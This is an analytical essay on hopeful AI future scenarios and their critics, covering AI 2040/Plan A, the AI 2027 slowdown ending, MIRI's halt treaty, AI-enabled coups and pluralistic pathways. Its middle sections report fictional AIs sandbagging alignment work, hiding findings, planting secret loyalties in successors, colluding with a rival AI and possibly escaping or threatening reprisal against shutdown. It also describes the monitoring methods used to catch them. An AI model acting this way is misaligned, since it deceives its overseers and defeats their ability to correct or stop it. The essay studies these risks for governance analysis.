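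Kokotajlo's defence is a valid reply to part of Friedman's case, since a writer can study whether a plan would succeed while assuming that somebody adopts it. But the AI Futures Project also called the plan "plausible enough to aim for" when it launched the text, so it cannot treat adoption as irrelevant. Friedman's point about bargaining also applies after the agreement is signed, which is the part of the story that the writers say they are predicting. He observes that inspectors can show that a country has broken the rules but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them as its power grows or shrinks.

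### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who critiqued drafts of *AI 2040* for the AI Futures Project, published an essay called *Selective Optimism* to accompany its release. He describes *AI 2040* as an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a set of recommendations. This form can show how the details of a good future fit together, but even readers who accept the stipulation cannot tell which parts the authors want, which they are indifferent to, and which they dislike but included for realism.

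Ngo's main example is the date in the title, 2040, when humanity hands control to AIs, two years after alignment becomes a science and one year after people begin to trust the systems. He wants a far slower handover, because most people could not understand such a change in that time, let alone consent to it. He asks whether 2040 is the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. According to Zvi, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs ask for time until 2100, people should give it to them. The most prominent date in the story was therefore chosen partly for narrative convenience, and a reader of the main text could easily mistake it for advice.

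Ngo also thinks this confusion has political effects. The writer of an optimistic forecast must decide how much optimism to allow, and leaves out whatever seems politically impossible. Slower and more democratic paths are then omitted, which makes them look even less possible. He sees the same problem in the scenario's race with China. Leaders in both countries may grow cautious because AI upsets politics at home, and a scenario that takes the race as given can make cooperation look naive. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, and that the text has to acknowledge this.

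To reduce the confusion, Ngo suggested deleting every date after the deal. Zvi disagrees, since critics would then have complained that the plan had no timetable. A better reason to keep the dates is that a story without them would hide many faults like the missing verification technology, which was discovered because the writers had to put two events in order. A writer could keep the dates in the working draft and give readers a range.

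For the problem of mixed purposes, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational assumptions from the realistic ones. This is a good remedy, but only for readers who open the supplement. He has also adopted one of Ngo's ideas. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists stories he would like somebody to write, including a "domestic-first" version in which America regulates its own companies before it seeks a deal.

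Séb Krier, who leads work on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, is more hostile to fictional scenarios in general. The AI Futures Project quotes his criticism at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier complains that such scenarios fix certain assumptions and force readers to argue within them, and that it is not very hard to design one that favours a chosen outcome. He also objects that they blend description, prediction and recommendation into one story, whose detail can create "a false sense of coherence". He likens Plan A's economics to a highly leveraged bet, in which one disputed assumption rests on another.

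The group denied that such stories are easy to rig. It said that while writing, it kept finding that an idea it liked contradicted another part of the plan, and had to give one of them up. It admitted to the blending, wished it had done better, and blamed the format. It wrote that scenarios are the worst way to recommend AI policy "except for all the other ways", which it said let authors avoid making any real claims about the future.

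That reply answers only half of the objection. Requiring consistency rules out many stories, but it leaves many others, including the one with the convenient three-month repair. Krier's remark about coherence concerns what readers come to believe, not how hard the writers worked.

Krier would rather governments worked by trial and error than followed a large plan drawn up in advance. The group answered that its deal would give them ten extra years of trial and error. As a reader pointed out in the comments, both can be right, because compulsory openness may give regulators more room to experiment and still be a very large change to make at the outset. The same reader thought that several of the 16 quotations the group listed as misrepresentations were just disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that the dispute over government power seemed to involve both misrepresentation and disagreement,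 and granted that more government involvement is a real drawback if one expects governments to use it badly.

Scrutiny cannot settle some of these disputes, because the two sides start from different premises. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a comment that Zvi reproduces that the plan's critics would be right if AI were a normal technology, but that its authors are closer to the truth if superintelligence is due around 2030. He proposed that both camps agree now on events that would settle the matter, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and agree to become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored earlier red lines. Even without an agreement, a scenario writer can name such events so that readers know what would count against the story.

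### Why detail persuades

Krier's suspicion of detail has experimental support. Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, because the probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Yet people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist,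 so the psychologists had another 119 people rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading made less sense. Of these, 82 per cent still rated the longer statement higher.

Expert knowledge did not help much. In the same research, 103 hospital doctors ranked the symptoms that patients in five cases were likely to have. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, while partial paralysis is very unusual. The list included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. In direct comparisons like this, the doctors ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone 91 per cent of the time on average.

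Tversky and Kahneman's tennis experiment is the one that most resembles a hopeful scenario. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to suppose that he reached the next final. Of these, 72 per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. This is impossible, because every match he loses the first set of and goes on to win is also one in which he loses the first set. Many positive AI scenarios also follow a setback with a recovery, usually a frightening incident and then a treaty. Writers include the incident to avoid utopianism, and it makes the story more honest, but it may also make the happy ending more believable than it should be.

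The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes another experiment from the same research, in which professional analysts made political forecasts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and gave higher figures. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the longer story easier to imagine, but it is only one of the ways relations might have collapsed.

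The way the question is presented changes how often people make the mistake. In the Linda problem, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability made it when the two statements were among eight they had to rank. When Tversky and Kahneman made the comparison obvious to 64 other graduate students who had taken statistics, only 36 per cent did. Asking people which statement they would bet on also helped, though 56 per cent still chose the longer one. A reader can make the same kind of comparison by putting "the two countries sign a treaty" beside "after an AI attack on a power grid, the two countries sign a treaty", and estimating the probability of the short version first. The subjects in these experiments were judging a line or two, whereas *AI 2040* is a long text whose footnotes give a sceptic more to dispute, so nobody knows how large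 the effect is on its readers.

Working through several scenarios does not solve the problem. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports exercises in which specialists imagined how various futures for Canada and Japan might come about, then gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. The flexible thinkers whom Tetlock calls foxes, usually his better forecasters, were the most prone to this, because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true. The error is easy to correct, if one remembers to, by scaling the probabilities so that they total 100 per cent. For example, estimates of 50 per cent for a race, 40 for a treaty and 40 for slow progress total 130, and scale down to about 38, 31 and 31.

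### One story and the class it stands for

A story whose steps are all very likely can still be improbable as a whole. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, if the steps are independent or if each 90 per cent is the chance of a step given all the earlier ones. Estimating the steps separately can give the wrong total, because one cause can affect them all. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that governments are competent, which gives each step a 98 per cent chance, and a 20 per cent chance that they are not, which gives each step a 58 per cent chance. Each step still has a 90 per cent chance overall (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58), but the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.58^10, or about 65 per cent. Steps can also work against one another, and then the true figure may be below 35 per cent. For example, the speed that gets a treaty signed may leave no time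 to build the inspection equipment.

According to Zvi, when Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, first read *AI 2040*, he felt that too many improbable things had to go right. Only later did he decide that the problem was hard and this was the best plan available. Zvi replies that every stretch of history contains unlikely events, so a scenario with none would be even less likely. That is true, but the same argument could defend any scenario, so the test is whether the ending depends on the unlikely events.

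A story can be very improbable even when the kind of ending it represents is not. Suppose an AI treaty could come in any of five years, after any of four kinds of incident, with its inspectors based in any of five cities, which makes 100 versions. If all are equally likely and the chance of some such treaty is 20 per cent, each version has a 0.2 per cent chance. Showing that one version is very improbable is therefore almost no evidence against a treaty.

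Some doubts, however, apply to every version of a hopeful scenario, and a defender cannot dismiss those as quibbles about details. Suppose every version needs two governments to sign an agreement, which has a 30 per cent chance, and then needs inspectors who can catch cheats, which has a 60 per cent chance if the governments sign. These versions together have a probability of at most 18 per cent. Adding more versions that need both conditions would not raise that limit, but finding a route that does without one of them could.

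A scenario is easier to test when its author marks which details the ending depends on. Larsen does this for one passage of *AI 2040*, in which the countries resume building more capable AI in January 2030 because they are confident that nobody can steal it. He explains that the date does not matter much, since the countries could wait longer. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible.

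The plan's rule that companies must publish all their AI research is a harder case. A co-author told a reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the plan could work with a weaker rule, yet the response describes public access to the code that trains AI as crucial for preventing an extreme concentration of power. A weaker rule might still prevent a reckless race but leave citizens less able to watch their governments, which would be a different ending. A writer therefore has to specify what the ending should protect before deciding what is essential to it.

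Larsen wants other people to write competing stories, partly for this reason. Some would change a single feature of Plan A, for example by limiting the number of chips more than the algorithms. That would address a concern raised by the researcher Tom Davidson. Plan A adds a great deal of computing power but keeps it away from research on more capable AI, and he fears that companies could quickly redirect it to that research if the deal collapsed. Other stories would follow different plans, such as an indefinite halt or a single international project. Larsen notes that nobody has publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Until somebody does, a reader who compares Plan A with a two-page proposal will find more faults in Plan A because it has more detail to check.

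### A checklist for a hopeful branch

The AI Futures Project thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than none, and most of these checks will fit one.

1. List the facts that nobody in the story controls, such as the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the rival's distance behind. Take a range for each from outside the story, and run the branch again at the unfavourable end.
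2. Label every important event as an assumed choice, a prediction, a wish or a convenience of the plot. Assume good choices only for the actor whom you are advising, and say on what date the assumption stops.
3. At each date, write down the most profitable move open to each government and company, including cheating and walking out. If the actor doesn't make that move, give its reason.
4. Continue past the signing ceremony, through a change of leader in each main country and at least one false alarm.
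5. For every device or institution that the ending needs, work out when somebody must start building it and who pays. If the starting date has passed, the branch needs a later date or another device.
6. Name people who lose something and have the power to object. Show what persuades them to accept the loss, or what happens when they refuse.
7. Estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply. Compare the result with your feeling about the finished story, and distrust the feeling if it is much higher.
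8. Mark the steps that every version of this ending needs. Write a second version that changes everything else, and a third in which the shakiest of the necessary steps fails.
9. Give the same treatment to the policy you like least, at the same length.
10. Name something that readers could observe by a stated date and that would show the branch is no longer open.

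## Endings that rest on central control

A scenario can reach central control when a government takes over its country's AI companies, several governments pool their research, or a treaty stops all AI developers at once. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* traces a government takeover through to superintelligence, so it shows in unusual detail who would hold power at each stage.

### From a suspect system to a committee

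The suspect system is Agent-4, which does most of OpenBrain's research. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its internal activity. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been putting effort into doing these tasks badly. Probes also detect thoughts of deception and takeover when the task gives no reason for them. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and a sceptical executive can explain away each finding when it is taken alone. The oversight committee votes narrowly to slow down.

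In the account by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies had been communicating. The copies now have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past work. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict one another. This reveals that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and was hiding the results so that it could make its successor loyal to itself.

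The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English. The team avoids training these thoughts to look good, because that would teach the model to disguise them. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. The researchers find a better training method by comparing its thoughts with the goals they intended. In January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

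Meanwhile OpenBrain has lost its lead over China. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the American government direct industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' leaders accept this partly because they get places in the merged project. The committee now consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All of them must approve any change to the "Spec", the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules.

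A settlement with China takes longer. In December, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and they agree on nothing. In February 2028 the President again rejects a compromise and chooses to race. By the summer both countries have superhuman systems, and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. It secretly offers to betray its government to the American superintelligence, Safer-4. The two AIs divide up the resources of space and agree to design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce their bargain. The White House knows the real terms, but Chinese leaders hear only about a peace treaty. Both countries then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Around 2030 the AIs organise a bloodless coup in China, elections follow, and countries join a world government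 that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

### Who holds power at the end

In this ending, one merged American project builds the most advanced AI, with a Chinese project close behind until the treaty. A committee of 10 to 20 people sets the limits, and nobody outside it can reliably stop it. If either country breaks the treaty, the AI Consensus-1 can stop that country. No later order or retraining can override its duty to enforce the treaty, so humans no longer have final control over enforcement. Almost everyone benefits, through a basic income, foreign aid and cures for many diseases. But inequality grows enormously, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AIs.

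Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open what the committee does with its power. In one version, members who favour democracy alert Congress, and the committee is too divided for anyone to turn all the AIs against Congress. Control then passes to Congress and perhaps back to the public. In the other, ambitious members purge their opponents and keep control indefinitely. The struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, but outsiders might not know even in 2030 whether the country was a democracy, though they could have peace, a good income and a recent election.

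The writers recommended neither ending. They endorsed the decision to slow down but not many of the choices after it, and they thought the story's assumptions about alignment were optimistic. Even so, AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, which introduced the scenario in 2025, described this branch as "utopia (sort of)". The group's 2026 summary is much harsher, giving the outcomes as extinction or irreversible concentration of power. The group now argues that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or a single person will control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It expects the AIs to offer those people various ways to proceed, some of which will amount to taking over the world. The 2025 story still included the possibility of a committee that gives its power back, which the 2026 summary omits.

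### What has to go right

Max Harms, who reviewed *AI 2027* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the race ending realistic but the slowdown ending a hopeful one that depends on several miracles. One of these is that Agent-4 stays in its data centre while a committee discusses switching it off. Harms expects that such a system would have read *AI 2027*, seen the danger, copied itself elsewhere as a precaution and set up some reprisal in case its owners shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Agent-4 has no need to escape, because if it continues to look loyal it will get to design its own successor. That is a good reason to stay until the memo leaks, but after that Agent-4 may soon be shut down.

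The country's leaders also have to believe the warning. Harms thinks that politicians, who are used to managing people, would ask for better oversight of the AI instead of the fundamentally different kind of AI they needed. Even if they understood, any country that went back to weaker models would fall behind. If both countries paused, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and continue there. Harms also doubts that American politics would stay so calm in an election year with the government this deeply involved in AI.

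Harms supports the readable reasoning, but it faces another objection. If researchers try fifty training methods and keep the one whose model has the most reassuring thoughts, they may have found the safest model or the one that is best at concealment. Avoiding direct training on the thoughts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the researchers are still choosing between models by how their thoughts look. Harms gives no probabilities for any of these failures, but an escape, a disbelieving president or a faster rival could each be enough to end the hopeful branch.

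In *LessDoom*, the blogger Sergey complains that the story ignores the main risk of an American slowdown, that China may win. A reader replied that if America slows down, China can too, and that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone whichever country built it. Sergey's complaint is slightly unfair, since OpenBrain does lose its lead, but the President restores OpenBrain's advantage within weeks by taking over its rivals' compute.

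That rescue is legally doubtful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act seems to allow the government to monopolise the compute needed for advanced AI. Whether a president could do this in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. A version in which a judge blocks the takeover for six months would test the ending harder and add the downside that Sergey finds missing.

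### A national project, a joint project and a halt

Supporters of central control argue that when developers compete, the cautious ones fall behind. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it if it stopped, and a government would have to enforce safety rules in only one place. Security may also improve. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from theft by a determined state without government help.

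These advantages depend on how far the control extends. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team compares four trajectories, two of which involve central control. In one, the United States runs a national project to dominate AI. In the other, the world builds an "off switch" (the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI) and uses it to halt development. In the remaining two trajectories, companies keep developing AI under light regulation, or rival states hold one another back by threatening sabotage. The team rates each trajectory for four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship.

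| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of a group that already favoured a halt. They describe how dangerous each trajectory would be once under way, so although the team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, that difficulty does not affect the ratings. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does could lower the national project's rating for loss of control, but its ratings for war and lock-in would still be high.

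**A national project** would aim to use aligned superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, suppress competing projects and perhaps impose an American-led order. The idea has official support. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, align its systems, turn its technical lead into lasting control and stop any of its own leaders from seizing power. It would end the race between American companies but may intensify the one with China. In the slowdown ending, Beijing considers war soon after OpenBrain gets half the world's compute, because it fears that it will never catch up.

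**A joint international project**, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, would bring the rivals into one organisation. Several governments would decide what to build, and each would have its own people inside who could object. This would remove the members' motive to race each other, but they would still need to work out how to align the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore mentions such a project only as something the world might try after a halt.

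Shared knowledge creates a further problem. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project launched *AI 2040*, one reader proposed keeping AI research secret from the public while American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if the researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. A joint project has the same weakness, since a member that leaves, or only pretends to stay, keeps what its scientists have learned.

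**An enforced halt** would stop anyone from building superintelligence for years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty for such a halt, under which an executive council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern a wider coalition. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough to ban training a new model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, although people could go on using R1 itself.

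To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Limiting chips would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a system that needs 100 times the legal limit today could be built within it in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban this research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violator, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work.

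The treaty has to be global because a partial halt does not last. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, they estimated that the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A halt also makes small-scale cheating more rewarding. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a hidden data centre with 5 per cent of the compute used before the halt could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. It could not compete with large monitored centres that kept running, but if those were all switched off, the cheat would gain a little every month, and over the years the advantage would go to whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

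Among these designs, only the halt gives researchers many years to work on alignment before anyone takes an irreversible step. One *AI 2040* author called an outright halt a serious proposal that "might even be better" than the group's own plan. But MIRI concedes that a halt is not a complete strategy. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has years of success behind it, misuse is under control and a globally monitored project exists to proceed carefully. Their halt would therefore probably end in something like a joint project, and the world would still have to decide who controls the result, though with more time and better science.

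### How a central project can turn on everyone else

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators have always depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can limit their power by refusing orders. Once AIs can do those jobs, a leader no longer needs these people's consent. Heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to exploit this. Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

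Three conditions make such a coup easier. The AI workforce may be loyal only to an institution's leaders. It may have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or only a few people may have access to AI that surpasses top experts at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. A national project that absorbs its competitors makes the last condition much more likely, because nobody outside the project has a comparable system to detect or resist a plot.

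*AI 2027* includes a plausible account of how a secret loyalty could spread. If the Spec tells the AIs to obey the company's chief executive, that person could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive alone, which might not be illegal. That generation then trains its successors in the same way. These AIs appear to obey the government and the public, who come to trust them and put them to work in ministries, factories and the armed forces. By the time their secret loyalty matters, they run the institutions that would have to resist, so the chief executive can turn temporary authority into permanent control.

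An honest central project can also fail through a mistake. By April 2028 in the slowdown ending, Safer-4 is far more intelligent than its overseers. AIs have written most of the tests and the safety case, the argument that the system is safe to use. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and the project goes on. If Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late. One project controls half the world's compute, and copies of one system do most of the project's thinking, so a single undetected fault can affect everything.

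Sergey recommends training many different AIs to watch one another, because a misaligned one would have to deceive the others or win them over. This helps only if the systems have different faults and no reason to collude. The slowdown ending is a discouraging example, because one of its two rival superintelligences turns out to be misaligned and the other makes a deal with it.

MIRI defends a halt against the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that on the present course, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. This is a reasonable defence of a halt, which would leave no superintelligence for anyone to seize, but it does not support the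 national project, which aims to build one.

### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether America should centralise AGI development, and asks how to make such a project safer if one goes ahead. The proposals draw on interviews with experts. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after every significant increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for alerting the President to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees could dissent through a representative who protected their anonymity, and the process would have to resolve complaints as well as record them.

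A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could forbid the project to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue. In the slowdown story, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate over Agent-4 because the evidence against it is inconclusive. Under the checkpoint rule, inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to stop, and the future would not have depended on a leaked memo and two votes. The rule would be much weaker by the time of Safer-4, when the project could produce an impressive safety case that no human could check. Hastings-Woodhouse's separate risk-monitoring team would have the same difficulty unless it had trustworthy AIs of its own.

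The committee in *AI 2027* guards against capture by insiders by letting every member, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of everything anyone asks the AIs. This makes it hard for one faction to plot against another. It also stops members from getting secret campaign advice during the election, and the committee ends up offering both main parties equal access. But the public cannot read the logs, so they offer no protection if the whole committee agrees to keep power. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

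Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Readable reasoning would make that easier, and in the story it helps to deter would-be plotters in late 2027. That protection ends in February 2028 with the arrival of Safer-3, which no longer thinks in a form that people can follow, so they have to rely on Safer-2 to understand it. To rule out secret loyalties, an auditor therefore has to examine the last system that humans can read and prevent anyone from tampering with the chain of systems that follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training AIs to refuse to help with secret changes to their successors' goals. This would make tampering harder, provided the first system in the chain has really learned to refuse.

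The lack of an outside check is the hardest failure to fix from within. Whistleblower protection helps, and so does a board that answers to Congress, as long as Congress can still enforce its decisions against a president who commands the AIs. Davidson and colleagues go further, recommending that projects share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. An army whose drones run on three companies' models is harder to subvert than one that depends on a single model. But a government that has closed its leading company's five nearest rivals may have nobody else to buy from. It could keep two or three separate projects under a common regulator, but it would then have to accept some of the competition it centralised to avoid.

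## Endings that rest on many independent actors

A pluralistic ending depends on the competition between AI developers that a central project tries to end. The hope is that if many people and institutions have capable AI, they can resist one another, and nobody has to rely on a committee's goodwill. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, observed in 2025 that people often mention such futures but rarely explore them in detail, and it then commissioned two detailed scenarios.

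### Two pathways to 2035

The Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, in August 2025. Petrini and Erkers drew on interviews with researchers, technologists and institutional decision-makers, and on several rounds of feedback. Vitalik Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl contributed to one scenario, and the economist Anton Korinek and the physicist Anthony Aguirre to the other. Their contributions were not endorsements, and Foresight offers the scenarios as starting points for criticism and stress-testing.

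In the *Tool AI* pathway, developers improve powerful systems that are narrow or closely supervised and hold back from general autonomous agents, hoping to get many of the benefits that other people expect from AGI. To spread the proceeds, national and regional "capital dividend funds" own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay citizens an income.

The other pathway is *d/acc*, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. According to the Substack dialogue *d/acc*, Buterin coined the term in a late 2023 essay in response to people who wanted to accelerate every technology. Supporters of d/acc want to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. In Foresight's story, falling costs and new sources of revenue make local energy profitable. Communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading with the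 grid and can disconnect from it during a blackout. The most successful projects sell services to the existing grid rather than trying to leave it. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, prediction markets and companies.

Petrini and Erkers admit that poverty remains a problem in the Tool AI world. They also admit that in the d/acc world, rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days while poorer regions stay vulnerable, which they call "resilience inequality". A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post objected that batteries able to store several days of power were still prohibitively expensive, that growing food under artificial light wastes energy, and that most scientists would rather specialise. The last two objections are minor, but the battery problem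 is more serious because a community that cannot afford to store its own power still depends on whoever runs the grid.

Foresight and the forecasting site Metaculus also turned milestones from the two stories into questions for forecasters. A $5,000 prize for the best comments closed in November 2025, and the questions stay open until 2030. The prize rewarded insight rather than accuracy, so it did not test either pathway. Even reaching a milestone on time would be weak evidence for the ending, since a country could have thousands of local power systems and still have one dominant AI company.

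The two pathways differ greatly on the four questions about power. Foresight's summaries leave some of these questions open, so the table fills the gaps with what each pathway would need to work.

| Question | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds advanced AI? | Many developers, but only as tools | Many developers, including open and local projects |
| Who sets its limits? | Governments, by law and agreement | No single body |
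| Who can stop a violator? | Governments acting together | Perhaps nobody, so defences have to limit the damage |
| Who receives the gains? | Owners, and citizens through dividend funds | Many communities, but the rich ones are better protected |

The Tool AI scenario is pluralistic about tools but relies on heavy control of all other AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay on keeping AI under human control, Aguirre wants to "close the Gates to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence" while developers build many other kinds of AI. Someone has to enforce that closure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre* lists his means of doing so: legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. The tool-builders lose if one country ignores all of these and builds an agent that outperforms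 every tool.

Supporters of Tool AI do not necessarily see it as permanent. Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred such a future "at least for the near term". The commenter on the launch post found this surprising, since only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. The project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution, which would leave the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared. Aguirre likewise writes of not replacing humanity "at least for a while". An account of Tool AI that stops in 2035 therefore leaves out the later decision about whether to build AGI, which supporters of Tool AI expect to face.

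### Buterin's argument that defence can keep up

A plural world without gatekeepers needs some other source of stability. Its supporters expect defences to spread about as fast as attacks, rivals to keep one another in check, people to have AI they can trust, and institutions to settle conflicts by bargaining. The most detailed argument about defence is Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He sets aside whether superhuman AI will arrive as early as 2027 and disputes another assumption, roughly as follows.

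1. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everybody else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were.
2. In the same story, people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and nanobots are an emerging technology by 2030.
3. People with technology that advanced could use it to defend themselves.
4. An AI that already holds a powerful position will hesitate to attack if the attack might even partly fail.
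5. So a leading AI's ability to wipe out everyone else is not a fixed fact about the future, and people can act now to reduce it.

Buterin tests this on the race ending, in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. He proposes better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. In his illustration, better air cuts transmission fourfold, prompt quarantine threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction (4 × 3 × 1.5). An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R0 of about 15, meaning that one case infects about 15 people in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8.

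That margin is narrow, because Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction, and at the lower end measles would still spread (15 ÷ 10 = 1.5). The threefold cut from quarantine also depends on people learning that they are infected. If tests miss a new pathogen as contagious as measles, the reduction falls to 4 × 1.5 = 6, and each case infects 2.5 others. Buterin therefore wants sensors that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the environment, since standard PCR tests detect only known sequences. He also thinks technology could do far better than his numbers.

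He is similarly hopeful about computer security, and admits that he is more hopeful than most specialists. A superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of bugs for an attacker who alone had one, but if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their software, leaving little to exploit. To resist a brilliantly persuasive AI, people would have their own AI, running on their own devices and acting in their interests. It could point out the persuader's tricks even if it were slightly less intelligent. Buterin concedes that getting one to everybody would be very difficult on a short timeline, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

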